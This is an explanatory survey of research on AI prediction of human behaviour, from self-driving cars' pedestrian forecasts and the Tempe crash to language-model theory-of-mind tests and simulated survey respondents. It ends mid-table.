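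The usual baseline is the constant-velocity model, which assumes that a person will keep walking in the same direction at the same speed. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller and colleagues (2020) showed that it could outperform the best neural networks of the time on standard recordings of pedestrians. They found that the networks had learned movement patterns specific to the places in their training data, which made their predictions less accurate elsewhere. They also found that knowing a person's earlier movements improved predictions very little once her latest step was known.

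Researchers have since reported that newer neural networks make smaller errors than the constant-velocity model, which assumes that people keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction. The improvement is clearest when researchers score only the best of 20 predicted paths. It is smaller when the network predicts a single path, and the constant-velocity model is still a necessary comparison for pedestrians. It is a much weaker baseline for cars, because roads bend and drivers brake for lights. Drivers also respond to what a driverless car does, and some driverless cars take this into account when planning their movements.

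A model with a low average error may still fail in the cases that matter most. Most people keep doing what they are doing, so a forecast that assumes constant velocity is usually close. But it predicts that a woman standing at the kerb will stay there, so it will be wrong if she steps into the road, which is when the car needs a warning.

### The collision in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which should have been enough time to stop. The software failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

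The software's forecast depended on how it had classified an object. It expected an object classified as a vehicle or bicycle to travel along its lane, and generally treated one classified as "other" as stationary. Over those few seconds it changed her classification repeatedly between vehicle, other and bicycle. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and so lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. A constant-velocity forecast that ignored the classification and kept her earlier positions would probably have shown her moving into the car's path.

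The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and the safety board found that the software's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. More observation could not have led the software to the right answer, just as it could not help the household robot when the cupboard was missing from its list of goals.

Uber's self-driving system recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It did not brake then, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms. By the end of the delay, a collision was unavoidable. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

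Prediction was only part of the cause. The board said the probable cause was that the human operator was looking at her phone and failed to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when it reclassified the object.

### Two later cases

In 2025, Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, recalled the software in 270 vehicles after an April collision in Las Vegas. According to the recall, the software could wrongly predict the movement of a car approaching slowly from the side. In Las Vegas, it predicted that such a car would keep going, but the driver stopped.

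In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation. According to its opening record, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car during the morning drop-off and had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge, and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact.

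By that account, the car had no movements from which to infer the child's intention until the child appeared, so it did not misread that intention. But a careful driver outside a school at drop-off time slows down even when no child is in sight, because one may run out. Investigators set out to examine whether the car had been cautious enough for those conditions. The investigation's opening record does not establish that a faulty prediction caused the collision.

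## Language models that read mental states

To predict what someone will do, an observer has to consider what that person believes, which may differ from what is true. A driver who can't see a child behind a parked van, for example, won't slow down for that child. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people, and psychologists often test it in children with a false-belief story. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who expects Sally to look in the box is relying on what the child knows instead of what Sally believes.

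Many language models can solve such stories, but *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu et al., 2026) cites studies in which small changes to the story or the prompt made models fail. If the basket and the box are made of glass, Sally can see the marble when she comes back, so she will look in the box. A model that has only learned how the familiar story ends would still answer "the basket". *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord et al., 2024) points out that many test stories state that a character "sees" or "does not notice" something, so a model may only need to match those words to answer correctly.

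Newer tests use longer stories with more characters, which may make them harder for reasons that have little to do with beliefs. Yi and colleagues gave GPT-4o three of these tests. MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM test whether a model can work out what people believe and are trying to achieve as they do things around a house. FanToM uses conversations in which some people miss part of what the others say. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it scored 61% on MMToM-QA, 42% on MuMa-ToM and 45% on FanToM. People in earlier studies scored 83%, 94% and 88%, respectively.

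The researchers then had GPT-4o translate each story into a formal list of events. An ordinary program used the list to work out where everything was and who had seen or heard what. With this record, GPT-4o scored 88%, 89% and about 80%, so its main difficulty had been keeping track of events. The record helped most with goals. On MMToM-QA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about beliefs 93% of the time without the record, but it was right about goals only 52% of the time, compared with 89% with the record.

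Some errors remained even when the record was correct. In one story, Karen opens a microwave, sees crisps inside and leaves them there. GPT-4o concluded that she had been looking for crisps, although someone who wanted them would presumably have taken them.

### The mouldy crisps

Gu and colleagues removed most of the need to keep track of events by using stories of only two sentences. The first gives a fact, and the second shows somebody acting without knowing it. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't mention what Mary can see, so the model has to realise that she can't see into a closed can. It then answers three questions:

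1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
3. Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

The first question tests explicit theory of mind (identifying a mental state), and the other two test applied theory of mind (using that mental state to predict or judge behaviour). SimpleToM has 1,147 stories about ten kinds of situation, such as buying second-hand goods with hidden flaws. Each story has three questions, for a total of 3,441. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and the researchers kept those that three human annotators all judged valid in every respect. Random guessing would score 50% on each question.

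| Model | What the person knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 34 points between the first question and the second, and GPT-4o's fell by 46. The smallest fall in the table was 11.5 points, for o1-preview. Both o1-preview and GPT-5 reason at length before they answer, but GPT-5 predicted behaviour no better than Claude 3 Opus, an older model that does not.

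A score of 15.3% on a two-way question is far worse than guessing, so GPT-4o must have been making a systematic error. It usually judged people as if they knew the fact revealed only to the reader. Rewording the third question didn't help, since GPT-4o and two other leading models never scored above 30% on any version.

The same error could stop an assistant from giving someone a warning they need. Gu and colleagues imagine an athlete called Matt who often eats at a burger restaurant. His AI assistant has read that the burgers contain a banned growth hormone. If it assumes that Matt knows this too, it will predict that he will refuse the burger, so it may not warn him.

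The researchers also asked people the questions for 50 of the stories. People's accuracy fell much less from one question to the next than the models' did. The comparison favours people, because human annotators had already removed every story they disagreed about, but it still shows that the models fail on questions that people find easy.

A score of 98% on the first question doesn't establish that a model can distinguish people who know something from people who don't, because the main character in every story is unaware of the key fact, as Mary is of the mould. A program would score 100% on the first question by always answering "no", and on the third by always answering "reasonable". Not all models answer "no" by default, since GPT-3.5 scored only 36.5% on the first question. But testing whether a model can make the distinction would require stories in which some of the characters do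 know the key fact.

### Missing ability or unused ability

The gap between the first question and the other two has two main explanations. The model may lack some of the reasoning needed to predict what Mary will do from what she knows, or it may have that ability but fail to use it unless prompted. If the second explanation is right, a better prompt could fix much of the problem.

Gu and colleagues found that asking models to think step by step helped only a little, because the models often reasoned about the wrong thing. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour, who doesn't know about the snake, sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would worry mainly about safety because of the snake, and predicted that he would keep away and call animal control. When the prompt also told GPT-4o to think about what each person was aware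 of, it correctly predicted that he would offer to help carry the toolbox.

Reminding the model of its earlier answer, by repeating the first question and that answer in the prompt before asking about behaviour, was more effective. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and GPT-4o's from 49.5% to 82.8%. On whether the behaviour was reasonable, Claude reached 84.1%, but GPT-4o reached only 42.2%, still worse than guessing. Combining the reminder with the instruction to think about awareness brought both models above 93% on both questions.

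*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) examined the two explanations in three smaller models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, was right about mental states 99.4% of the time but about behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Its accuracy on behaviour rose to 63.2% with the reminder, to 37.1% with a brief round of training on an answered question before each test question, and to 69.7% with both.

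This recovery is good evidence that the model had some of the ability but wasn't using it. The reminder contains the model's own answer, so it adds no fact that the model couldn't have produced itself. But it also picks out the one fact on which the prediction depends, and that may matter more. The experimenters knew that the mould was important and that they should ask whether Mary knew about it. In an ordinary conversation there may be hundreds of facts that the other person might or might not know, and a model that can't tell which of them matter would get no such help.

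Saxena and colleagues also tried replacing the reminder in the prompt with an answered example. Llama's accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. Both should have improved if the model had learned to apply Mary's mental state in general, so it may have learned only which kind of answer tends to be right.

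Other results suggest that the models lack some ability. DynToM uses longer stories in which people's mental states change from scene to scene. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of the correct mental states, so the models should only have had to reason about how those states relate and change. On questions with seven or eight options, Qwen-2.5-7B still scored only 42.2%, Llama 22.0% and GPT-oss-20B 14.5%. A better prompt might raise these scores, so the researchers don't treat them as proof of a permanent limit. They conclude that both explanations remain open.

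The gap also varies by test. It was at most 8.5 points on OpenToM, a set of stories with several characters, and on DynToM, Qwen did better on the applied questions than on the explicit ones. Even on SimpleToM, results for the same model can vary. Gu and colleagues had measured a gap of about 50 points for Llama-3.1-8B, instead of 70, with scores of 88.1% on mental states and 38.5% on behaviour.

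The models in the October study are small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and the most capable models of 2026 may behave differently. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 891 SimpleToM questions for two newer models, neither of which was among the strongest available. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 67.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna scored 49.7%. GPT-5 had averaged 67.7% over the three questions in the original study. The new scores give no sign that the problem has disappeared, but they combine all three questions, so they don't show how large the gap is.

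Comparing scores between the two studies is also risky. The same version of GPT-3.5 averaged 24.4% in the original study and 55.2% in the new one, which used different prompts and only some of the original questions.

Chung and colleagues focused on Jev, a model that chooses from a list of options and gives each a probability. When Jev gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 90%, it was wrong on 35% of the SimpleToM questions but on fewer than 2% of those from ToMATO, another theory-of-mind test. An engineer who had checked Jev's calibration only on ToMATO would therefore trust it far too much on questions like the one about Mary.

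### Forecasting a conversation

Mary has two possible actions, and the story makes one much more likely. Predicting how a conversation will continue is harder, because a person can respond in many reasonable ways. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of prediction using real conversations from counselling, emotional support and attempts at persuasion.

In the first task, a model reads part of a conversation and chooses from four descriptions of a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, feelings, knowledge or trust in the other person. In the second, the model receives the correct descriptions without the conversation and chooses which of four continuations came next. GPT-5 scored between 93% and 95% on the first task, depending on the type of conversation, but 15% to 17% on the second, below the 25% expected from guessing.

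GPT-5 did worse than guessing because the researchers had GPT-4o write wrong continuations designed to resemble the real one. When they replaced these with extracts from unrelated conversations, GPT-5 scored 95% on counselling, 92% on emotional support and 62% on persuasion. That version is too easy, since a model can often find the answer by matching the topic. The scores differ so much between the two versions that neither is a general measure of how well GPT-5 forecasts conversations.

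Gemini 3 Pro scored between 80% and 87% on the harder version, so a language model can do well on it. On a sample of 20 questions, a professional counsellor got all of them right, while Gemini 3 Pro and an expert who co-wrote the paper each scored 80%. With so few questions, the counsellor's true accuracy could be as low as 83%.

The researchers tested whether Gemini had just memorised the answers by changing the mental states so that none of the continuations fitted. Gemini then chose "none of the above" between 80% and 95% of the time. However, Mistral 24B chose it at least 97% of the time, despite scoring below 8% on the original questions. A model can evidently pass this check without being able to do the task, which weakens the evidence from Gemini's result.

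Yadav and colleagues also gave Mistral the reasoning Gemini wrote for the counselling questions, with the option letters hidden. Mistral's score rose from 6% to 60% with Gemini's reasoning, but only to 7% with GPT-5's. Gemini's reasoning may contain a method that other models can follow, or Mistral may have worked out Gemini's answer from it, since the reasoning still discussed the options and ruled some out.

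Yadav and colleagues withheld the conversation to prevent models from relying on the topic, and they found that accuracy improved as they restored more of it. The low scores therefore show that most of these models can't predict a person's next words from a description of their mental state. A chatbot normally sees the conversation, so the scores don't measure how often it would be wrong about its user's next reply.

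### Acting on what a partner knows

In a 2025 position paper, Matthew Riemer and colleagues argue that theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" for language models. They distinguish literal theory of mind, such as answering questions about another person, from functional theory of mind, which means adapting one's own behaviour to that person. A tutor who correctly tells a colleague that a pupil has misunderstood fractions, then gives the pupil an explanation that assumes she understands them, shows literal but not functional theory of mind. On this view, a high score on a question-and-answer test is poor evidence that a model will work well with a partner.

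*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests both abilities on the same tasks. Language models control two or more characters in a simulated house. Each character has private information, can enter only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. For instance, one character may put a bowl on a table in a room that another character can't enter, even though the second character needs to know the bowl is there. The characters succeed if everything ends up where it should be. Afterwards, the researchers ask each model what the other characters know.

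On the harder half of the tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts. The paper contrasts this 0% with an average of 45% on the questions about beliefs, but the 45% is an average over single attempts. By that measure, the models completed about 5% of the tasks, which is still far below 45%. In one failure, a character opened a fridge but never told the partners who needed to know. In another, a character repeatedly asked a partner to do something in a room the partner couldn't enter. Of 40 failures the researchers examined, 37 involved this kind of poor coordination.

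On the standard half, by contrast, Gemini-Pro completed 39% of the tasks but answered 28% of the questions correctly, and Gemini-Flash completed 43% and also answered 28% correctly. A model can therefore act successfully without being able to report what its partner knows, perhaps because some tasks don't depend much on that knowledge. The way the researchers produced the harder tasks may also have widened the opposite gap on that half. They gave a task-writing program examples, 90% of which leading models had failed to complete, so the new tasks were likely to be hard to complete but not necessarily hard to answer questions about.

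There is still a reasonable case for question-and-answer tests. Yadav and colleagues argue that giving every model the same correct description of a mental state lets researchers tell where an error arises. If a model misjudges a partner and then acts badly, the misjudgement alone may explain the bad action. Live tasks also require other skills, such as planning. Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that models could complete when every character had all the information, but a model that understands its partners may still plan badly when it can send only a few messages.

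SimpleToM also shows that questions can expose a model's failure to use a mental state, as long as they ask about behaviour. The objection is strongest when a high score is treated as evidence of skill with a real partner. EnactToM doesn't provide that evidence either, because its partners are other language models, which may respond quite differently from a person who is tired, impatient or unfamiliar with the task.

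### Reading body movement

A written story states what people do, but a robot or camera system has to infer that from images. Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested this with videos that show a person's joints as dots on a black background. People can recognise actions and even intentions from such dots without seeing a face, objects or surroundings. The models chose from three descriptions of what the person was doing, such as dancing, sweeping the floor or climbing a ladder.

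The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between about 34% and 41%, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing. The human score was 93%, but it came from only two people. Later models have overtaken the ones tested.

The test may also have given the models too little information. They received eight consecutive small frames from the middle of each video, which would cover about a quarter of a second at 30 frames per second. That may be too short for any viewer to tell sweeping from mopping. A fairer test would give people the same eight frames.

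Models have also done worse than people at understanding ordinary video, which contains many more clues. Kadambi and colleagues cite ECBench, a test of understanding video filmed from a first-person view, on which GPT-4o scored about 50% and people about 95%. They also cite MotionBench, on which leading models correctly answered 55% to 58% of questions about movement. Neither test directly measures how well models infer intentions. But a system that mistakes one movement for another lacks the evidence it needs to infer what the person is trying to do, and a reminder about mental states would not supply it.

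## Simulating how people will react

Suppose a baker wants to know which of four new cakes her customers will buy. She could describe each customer to a language model and ask which cake that person would choose. She wouldn't need to work out what any of them believes or intends. Researchers make such forecasts in three main ways.

The cheapest method is persona prompting, which gives the model a short description of a person, such as a 34-year-old nurse from Ohio who votes Republican, and asks it to answer as she would. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues, 2026) describes an early success in which researchers gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of people from American election surveys. The distribution of its answers tracked the opinions of the matching groups, and the researchers called the method "silicon sampling".

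Another method replaces the short description with a long record of one real person, such as an interview transcript or answers to hundreds of survey questions. Researchers often call the result a digital twin. This method costs more because someone has to question the person first.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Engineers train it further on records of people's past choices so that its outputs resemble those choices. This takes a lot of data, but the model can then make predictions about people who were not in the records.

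### Averages, effects and individuals

Suppose 100 customers each choose a cake. Forty choose lemon, 30 chocolate, 20 almond and 10 ginger. A program predicts exactly those totals but assigns the choices to customers at random. The baker could use this forecast to order the right amount of ingredients. But on average the program will assign lemon to only 16 of the 40 customers who chose it, and across all four cakes it will predict the correct choice for only 30 of the 100 customers.

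A program that predicted lemon for all 100 customers would be right about 40 of them, so it would be better at forecasting individuals. But a baker who relied on it would make 100 lemon cakes when only 40 customers wanted lemon.

The baker may instead want to know what effect a change would have. Suppose she cuts the price of the ginger cake and sales rise from 10 to 15. A program that predicted a rise from 30 to 35 would have the effect right but both totals wrong. One that predicted a rise from 10 to 20 would start from the right total but predict twice the real effect.

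A simulation can correctly predict a population's average response, the effect of a change on that average, or one person's response, and still fail to predict the other two.

### Predicting a population's average

Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) compares simulated answers with those of real Americans in three surveys from January, March and April 2026. Pew's researchers built digital twins by giving Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, extended profiles of survey respondents. The simulated results differed from the real ones by 12 percentage points on average. A simple random sample of 1,000 people would rarely be off by more than about three points through chance alone.

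The average error was 16 points for Republicans and people who lean Republican, 15 for Black adults and 12 for college graduates. The March survey, which included factual questions about international affairs and the US Constitution, had the largest error of the three surveys, at almost 15 points. This may be partly because a language model can answer many factual questions that people get wrong.

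Changing the model did not reliably fix the problem. *Appendix B* (Pew Research Center, 2026) shows that when Pew repeated the January survey with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the two models came within five points of the truth on different sets of questions. Without a real poll for comparison, a user could not tell which questions those were.

Some more favourable results use correlation, a less demanding measure. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*, researchers in Israel had GPT-4 estimate the average answer to each question in two personality questionnaires before 600 people completed them. The estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.71 and 0.85, so GPT-4 could distinguish statements that people tend to agree with from those they tend to reject. But correlation doesn't penalise a constant error, so the results would have been the same if every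 estimate had been a full point too high on the five-point scale.

*MOSAIC* (2025) compares the reactions of 204 people to social media posts with those of 204 simulated users, each given a persona based on one of those people. People gave about two more likes per post, and the simulated users wrote about two more comments. The paper concludes that the simulated users "closely mirror" people, but its statistical test compares only the two groups' averages, so the result would be the same if each simulated user had been paired with the wrong person.

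### Predicting the effect of a change

In a typical survey experiment, some people read a message, others don't, and everybody answers the same question. The difference between the two groups' average answers is the effect of the message. Ashwini Ashokkumar and her colleagues used GPT-4 to predict such effects:

1. They wrote profiles of fictional Americans, including age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook.
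2. They gave GPT-4 a profile together with the message and the survey question, and recorded its answer.
3. They did the same for many profiles in every group of the experiment.
4. They averaged the answers within each group and subtracted one average from the other.

In a working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the effects GPT-4 predicted and the real effects. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 70 experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It also reports a strong correlation, with accuracy similar to that of pooled human forecasts. Some of the results may have been in GPT-4's training data, but memorization can't explain all of its accuracy, because the correlation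 was also high for studies that were not public when its training data ended.

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large an effect would be. Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, writes that its estimates were about twice the real size. taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* adds that human forecasters made the same error. Researchers can't rely on halving the predictions to correct them, because the factor may differ for a new kind of message.

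If a simulation overestimates an effect by a factor of two, a researcher who uses it to plan an experiment will recruit only about a quarter of the participants needed, because detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that a useful message had no effect.

The predictions were also less accurate for a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, although expert forecasters did about as badly. According to taz, this collection included field experiments, which measure what people do outside a survey. Reactions to a text in a questionnaire may be easier for a language model to predict, since it only has to produce the answer such a text usually gets.

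Interactions, where an effect depends on something else, are harder still to predict. For example, a price cut might attract students but make no difference to pensioners. *The AI interviewer* cites a study that used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. The baker might therefore learn from a simulation that a price cut would increase sales, but she should be less confident about which customers it would attract.

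These results support using simulations alongside evidence from people. Bickley notes that GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* likewise describes simulated responses as unreliable substitutes for human subjects and studies how they can supplement human data.

### Ranking headlines

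Personas may add nothing to a simulation's accuracy, or even reduce it. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, tested this with headline experiments from Upworthy, a website that showed different headlines for the same story to different visitors and counted the clicks. He selected 190 experiments in which one headline had clearly won.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each scored every headline in two ways. In one, the model played ten different people, scoring the headline three times as each. In the other, it scored the headline 30 times as a generic reader. The headline with the highest average score was the predicted winner.

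| Model | Correct winner, ten personas | Correct winner, generic reader |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42% | 62% |

The personas made both models worse by 16 to 20 percentage points, and also worse at ranking the headlines. On a scale where 0 means no relation to the real order and 1 means a perfect match, the personas scored about 0.08 and 0.09, compared with 0.34 for the generic reader in both models.

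Upworthy may not have assigned headlines to visitors at random during part of 2013 and 2014. When Maiorano excluded that period, the generic reader still picked more winners than the personas, but the difference in Gemini's rankings was no longer clear. In a less controlled comparison using Reddit posts, the personas did better than the generic reader. Maiorano had also already examined the Upworthy results, and he used only one set of ten personas. The study is weak evidence against personas in general, but a good reason to test a panel of personas against a generic reader before paying for the panel.

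### Predicting one person's reaction

Bojić and colleagues tested whether language models could predict how a particular person would react to a particular post. In November 2025, 1,511 adults in Serbia answered questions about themselves and then reacted to 56 posts about entertainment, lifestyle, news and politics. They could like or dislike a post, comment on it, share it or do nothing.

The researchers wrote three descriptions of each person, one with only demographic facts, one with only attitudes, and one with both. They gave each description to 27 language models, which made almost 6.9 million predictions in total. A model's score for each post reflects how many of the five possible reactions it correctly marked as chosen or not chosen.

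Average accuracy was 70.7%. Revista Bula, a Brazilian magazine, reports that the best model, Grok 3 Mini Fast, scored 76.3% and the worst, GPT-4o mini, 62.9%. It also reports that always predicting the most common answers would have scored about 79.3%. For example, few people said they would share any given post, so a program that never predicted a share would nearly always be right about sharing. If the 79.3% figure is correct, even the best model did worse than this method, which ignores both the person and the post.

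The researchers then gave some of the best models a simpler task: predicting whether the person would like or dislike the post. They compared the models with a text classifier that weights words by how often they appear in one text and how rare they are in others. According to *Can you out-predict the AI?*, a summary on Bojić's website, the classifier used the same descriptions and posts as the language models.

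| Method | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Always "like" | Almost 70% | 0 |
| Best language models | 67% | 0.29 |
| Text classifier | 69% | 0.36 |

The language models learned something from the descriptions and posts, since their MCC was above 0 and their balanced accuracy was about 65.5%. They would be somewhat useful to a company that wanted to know which kinds of people might dislike a post, but they would be wrong about any given person roughly a third of the time.

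Bojić and colleagues infer from the classifier's better score that the language models were using the meaning of the text rather than simulating individuals. The comparison alone doesn't establish this, because the classifier might have scored better as a result of learning from examples of people's reactions, which the language models didn't have. The comparison does show that a company with a record of past reactions may get better forecasts from a much cheaper program.

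Richer profiles usually improved predictions only slightly, which is better evidence that the models did little to simulate individuals. In the first test, according to Revista Bula, the most detailed profiles raised accuracy only from 69.6% to 71.5%. On the like-or-dislike task, there was almost no gain. Political posts were an exception. When the profile included the person's political position, a model's ability to identify who would reject a political post rose from 57% to 66% in some conditions.

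The models were also better at predicting reactions to positive posts (67.9%) than to negative ones (54.8%). A company that used them to check whether an announcement would anger people would therefore be relying on their weaker predictions.

### When more detail helps

Extra detail can make predictions worse. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes a test in which simulated readers predicted whether a marketing email would get many or few clicks. Readers defined only by age and gender were right 70% of the time, while those with detailed customer profiles were right 58.6% of the time. These percentages are consistent with a test of as few as 70 emails, in which case the difference would be only eight emails.

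One explanation is that models often rely on stereotypes. Bojić and colleagues cite a study of personas with unusual combinations of views, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Models were 9.7% less accurate with these personas than with typical ones, and often gave the view expected of a typical liberal. A long profile is useful mainly because it describes how someone differs from others in the same group, and a model that relies on a stereotype ignores that information.

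Park and colleagues had more success with long interviews. They put transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans into a model's prompts and had it answer a standard social survey as each person. In the original version of the study, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later, compared with 71% for simulations given only demographic facts. People repeated about 80% of their answers, so the interview-based simulations got about 68% of answers right and the demographic ones about 57%.

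The largest test of digital twins found almost no such gain. It appeared as a preprint, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, in 2025 and in *Science Advances* in 2026. Tianyi Peng of Columbia University and his colleagues used records of 1,784 people, each of whom had answered more than 500 questions on subjects including personality, abilities and finances. They gave each record to GPT-4.1, then compared its answers with the person's own in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes and covered topics such as sharing false news and applying for jobs. InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026) gives the main results.

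| Information about the person | Accuracy score (0 to 1) | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | Not given |
| Random answers | 0.629 | Not given |

A score of 0.748 is only 0.119 above the 0.629 that random answers scored. GPT-4.1 achieved almost nine-tenths of that improvement without any information about the person, which it could do by giving answers that many people would give.

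The correlation is a better measure of whether a twin captures differences between people. It was higher with the full record than with the demographic facts, so the extra information helped a little. But a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people's answers. Olivier Toubia, one of the researchers, compared it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

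The twins also differed from one another less than the real people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *الذكاء الاصطناعي حاول صنع «نسخة رقمية» من الإنسان... فماذا حدث؟*. The twins were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. Their answers were too rational and showed too much knowledge, except in classic experiments whose results appeared in GPT-4.1's training data. Their answers also showed too much trust in technology, and more willingness than people's answers did to accept algorithms that assess job applicants.

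The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Park and colleagues' survey asked about attitudes and circumstances, which people are likely to discuss in a two-hour interview about their lives, so the transcripts may have contained many of the answers or strong clues to them. The digital-twin study asked about new situations that the records did not cover directly. A closer match between the records and the questions would also explain why political information helped Bojić and colleagues' models with political posts. If so, last month's receipts would help a baker predict what a customer will buy more than a personality test would.

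### Training a model on human choices

Centaur is the best-known attempt to improve predictions by fine-tuning. According to heise online's *Study*, its developers fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments. ForkLog's *Scientists Develop AI Model Mimicking Human Behavior* reports that the collection covers 160 experiments, 60,092 people and more than 10 million choices. In a typical task, a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and learns which one pays more.

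The developers described Centaur in *Nature* in 2025. Live Science's *New AI system can 'predict human behavior in any situation'* gives its accuracy as 64%. That figure is hard to interpret because the experiments offer different numbers of options, so the score expected from random guessing varies between them. A comparison with older psychological models, each designed for particular tasks, is more informative. Centaur was better than these models at predicting the choices of people who were not in its training data. It also predicted choices well when the developers changed the story or structure of a task.

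Critics argue that this doesn't make Centaur a model of the human mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall a sequence of 256 digits, whereas people typically manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with a command to choose a particular option. Centaur often still chose the answers that people had given to the original task, which suggests that it had learned patterns in the answers without needing to understand the question.

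A third criticism is that Centaur's main tests had it predict only a person's next choice, given their earlier choices in the same experiment. Those earlier choices help because someone who has just chosen the left-hand machine ten times will probably choose it again. When other researchers had Centaur generate whole sequences of choices without a real person's choices in the prompt, its behaviour diverged from people's.

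The developers' strongest evidence against these criticisms is Centaur's success on altered and unfamiliar tasks, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised answers. Centaur's superhuman memory may not matter to someone who wants good predictions in similar experiments, but it matters more to someone using the model in a new setting, where the shortcuts it has learned may fail. Headlines about predicting behaviour "in any situation" go far beyond the evidence, since a laboratory game with slot machines has little in common with deciding to leave a job.

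Fine-tuning has also improved predictions of how groups answer surveys. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. On studies outside the training data, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% more closely than before training. A model could improve in this way at predicting groups without getting any better at predicting a given person.

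Training a model to write what a particular person would write can improve the style but make the content less accurate. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager et al., 2026) reports that models trained to predict users' comments produced more realistic length and sentence structure, but the meaning was further from what the users had written. Training also made it unnecessary to include a written biography in the prompt, because the trained models could get the same information from the user's past behaviour.

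### Simulated customers

Companies use simulated people to test AI agents, such as those that handle airline bookings. The simulated customer explains a problem, the agent tries to solve it, and the company measures how often the agent succeeds. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how realistic these simulated customers are. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents, and compared them with 31 language-model simulators that had used the same agent.

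The overall score, from 0 to 100, is the average of six others. Four compare how simulated and real customers behave. For each kind of behaviour, such as being polite, the score is twice the smaller of the two groups' values, divided by the sum of both values and multiplied by 100. If real customers thanked the agent in 10% of their messages and simulated customers did so in 30%, the score would be 2 × 10 / (10 + 30) × 100 = 50. The other two scores compare how often the agent succeeded with each group and how each group rated it afterwards.

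The researchers also compared separate groups of people with one another, which gives a realistic upper limit. The table shows the scores from these comparisons beside those of DeepSeek-V3.1, the simulator with the highest overall score.

| What the score compares | People with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 with people |
|---|---|---|
| Style of communication | 87 | 45 |
| How they give information | 98 | 87 |
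| How they seek clarification | 88 | 75 |
| Reaction to the agent's errors | 94 | 88 |
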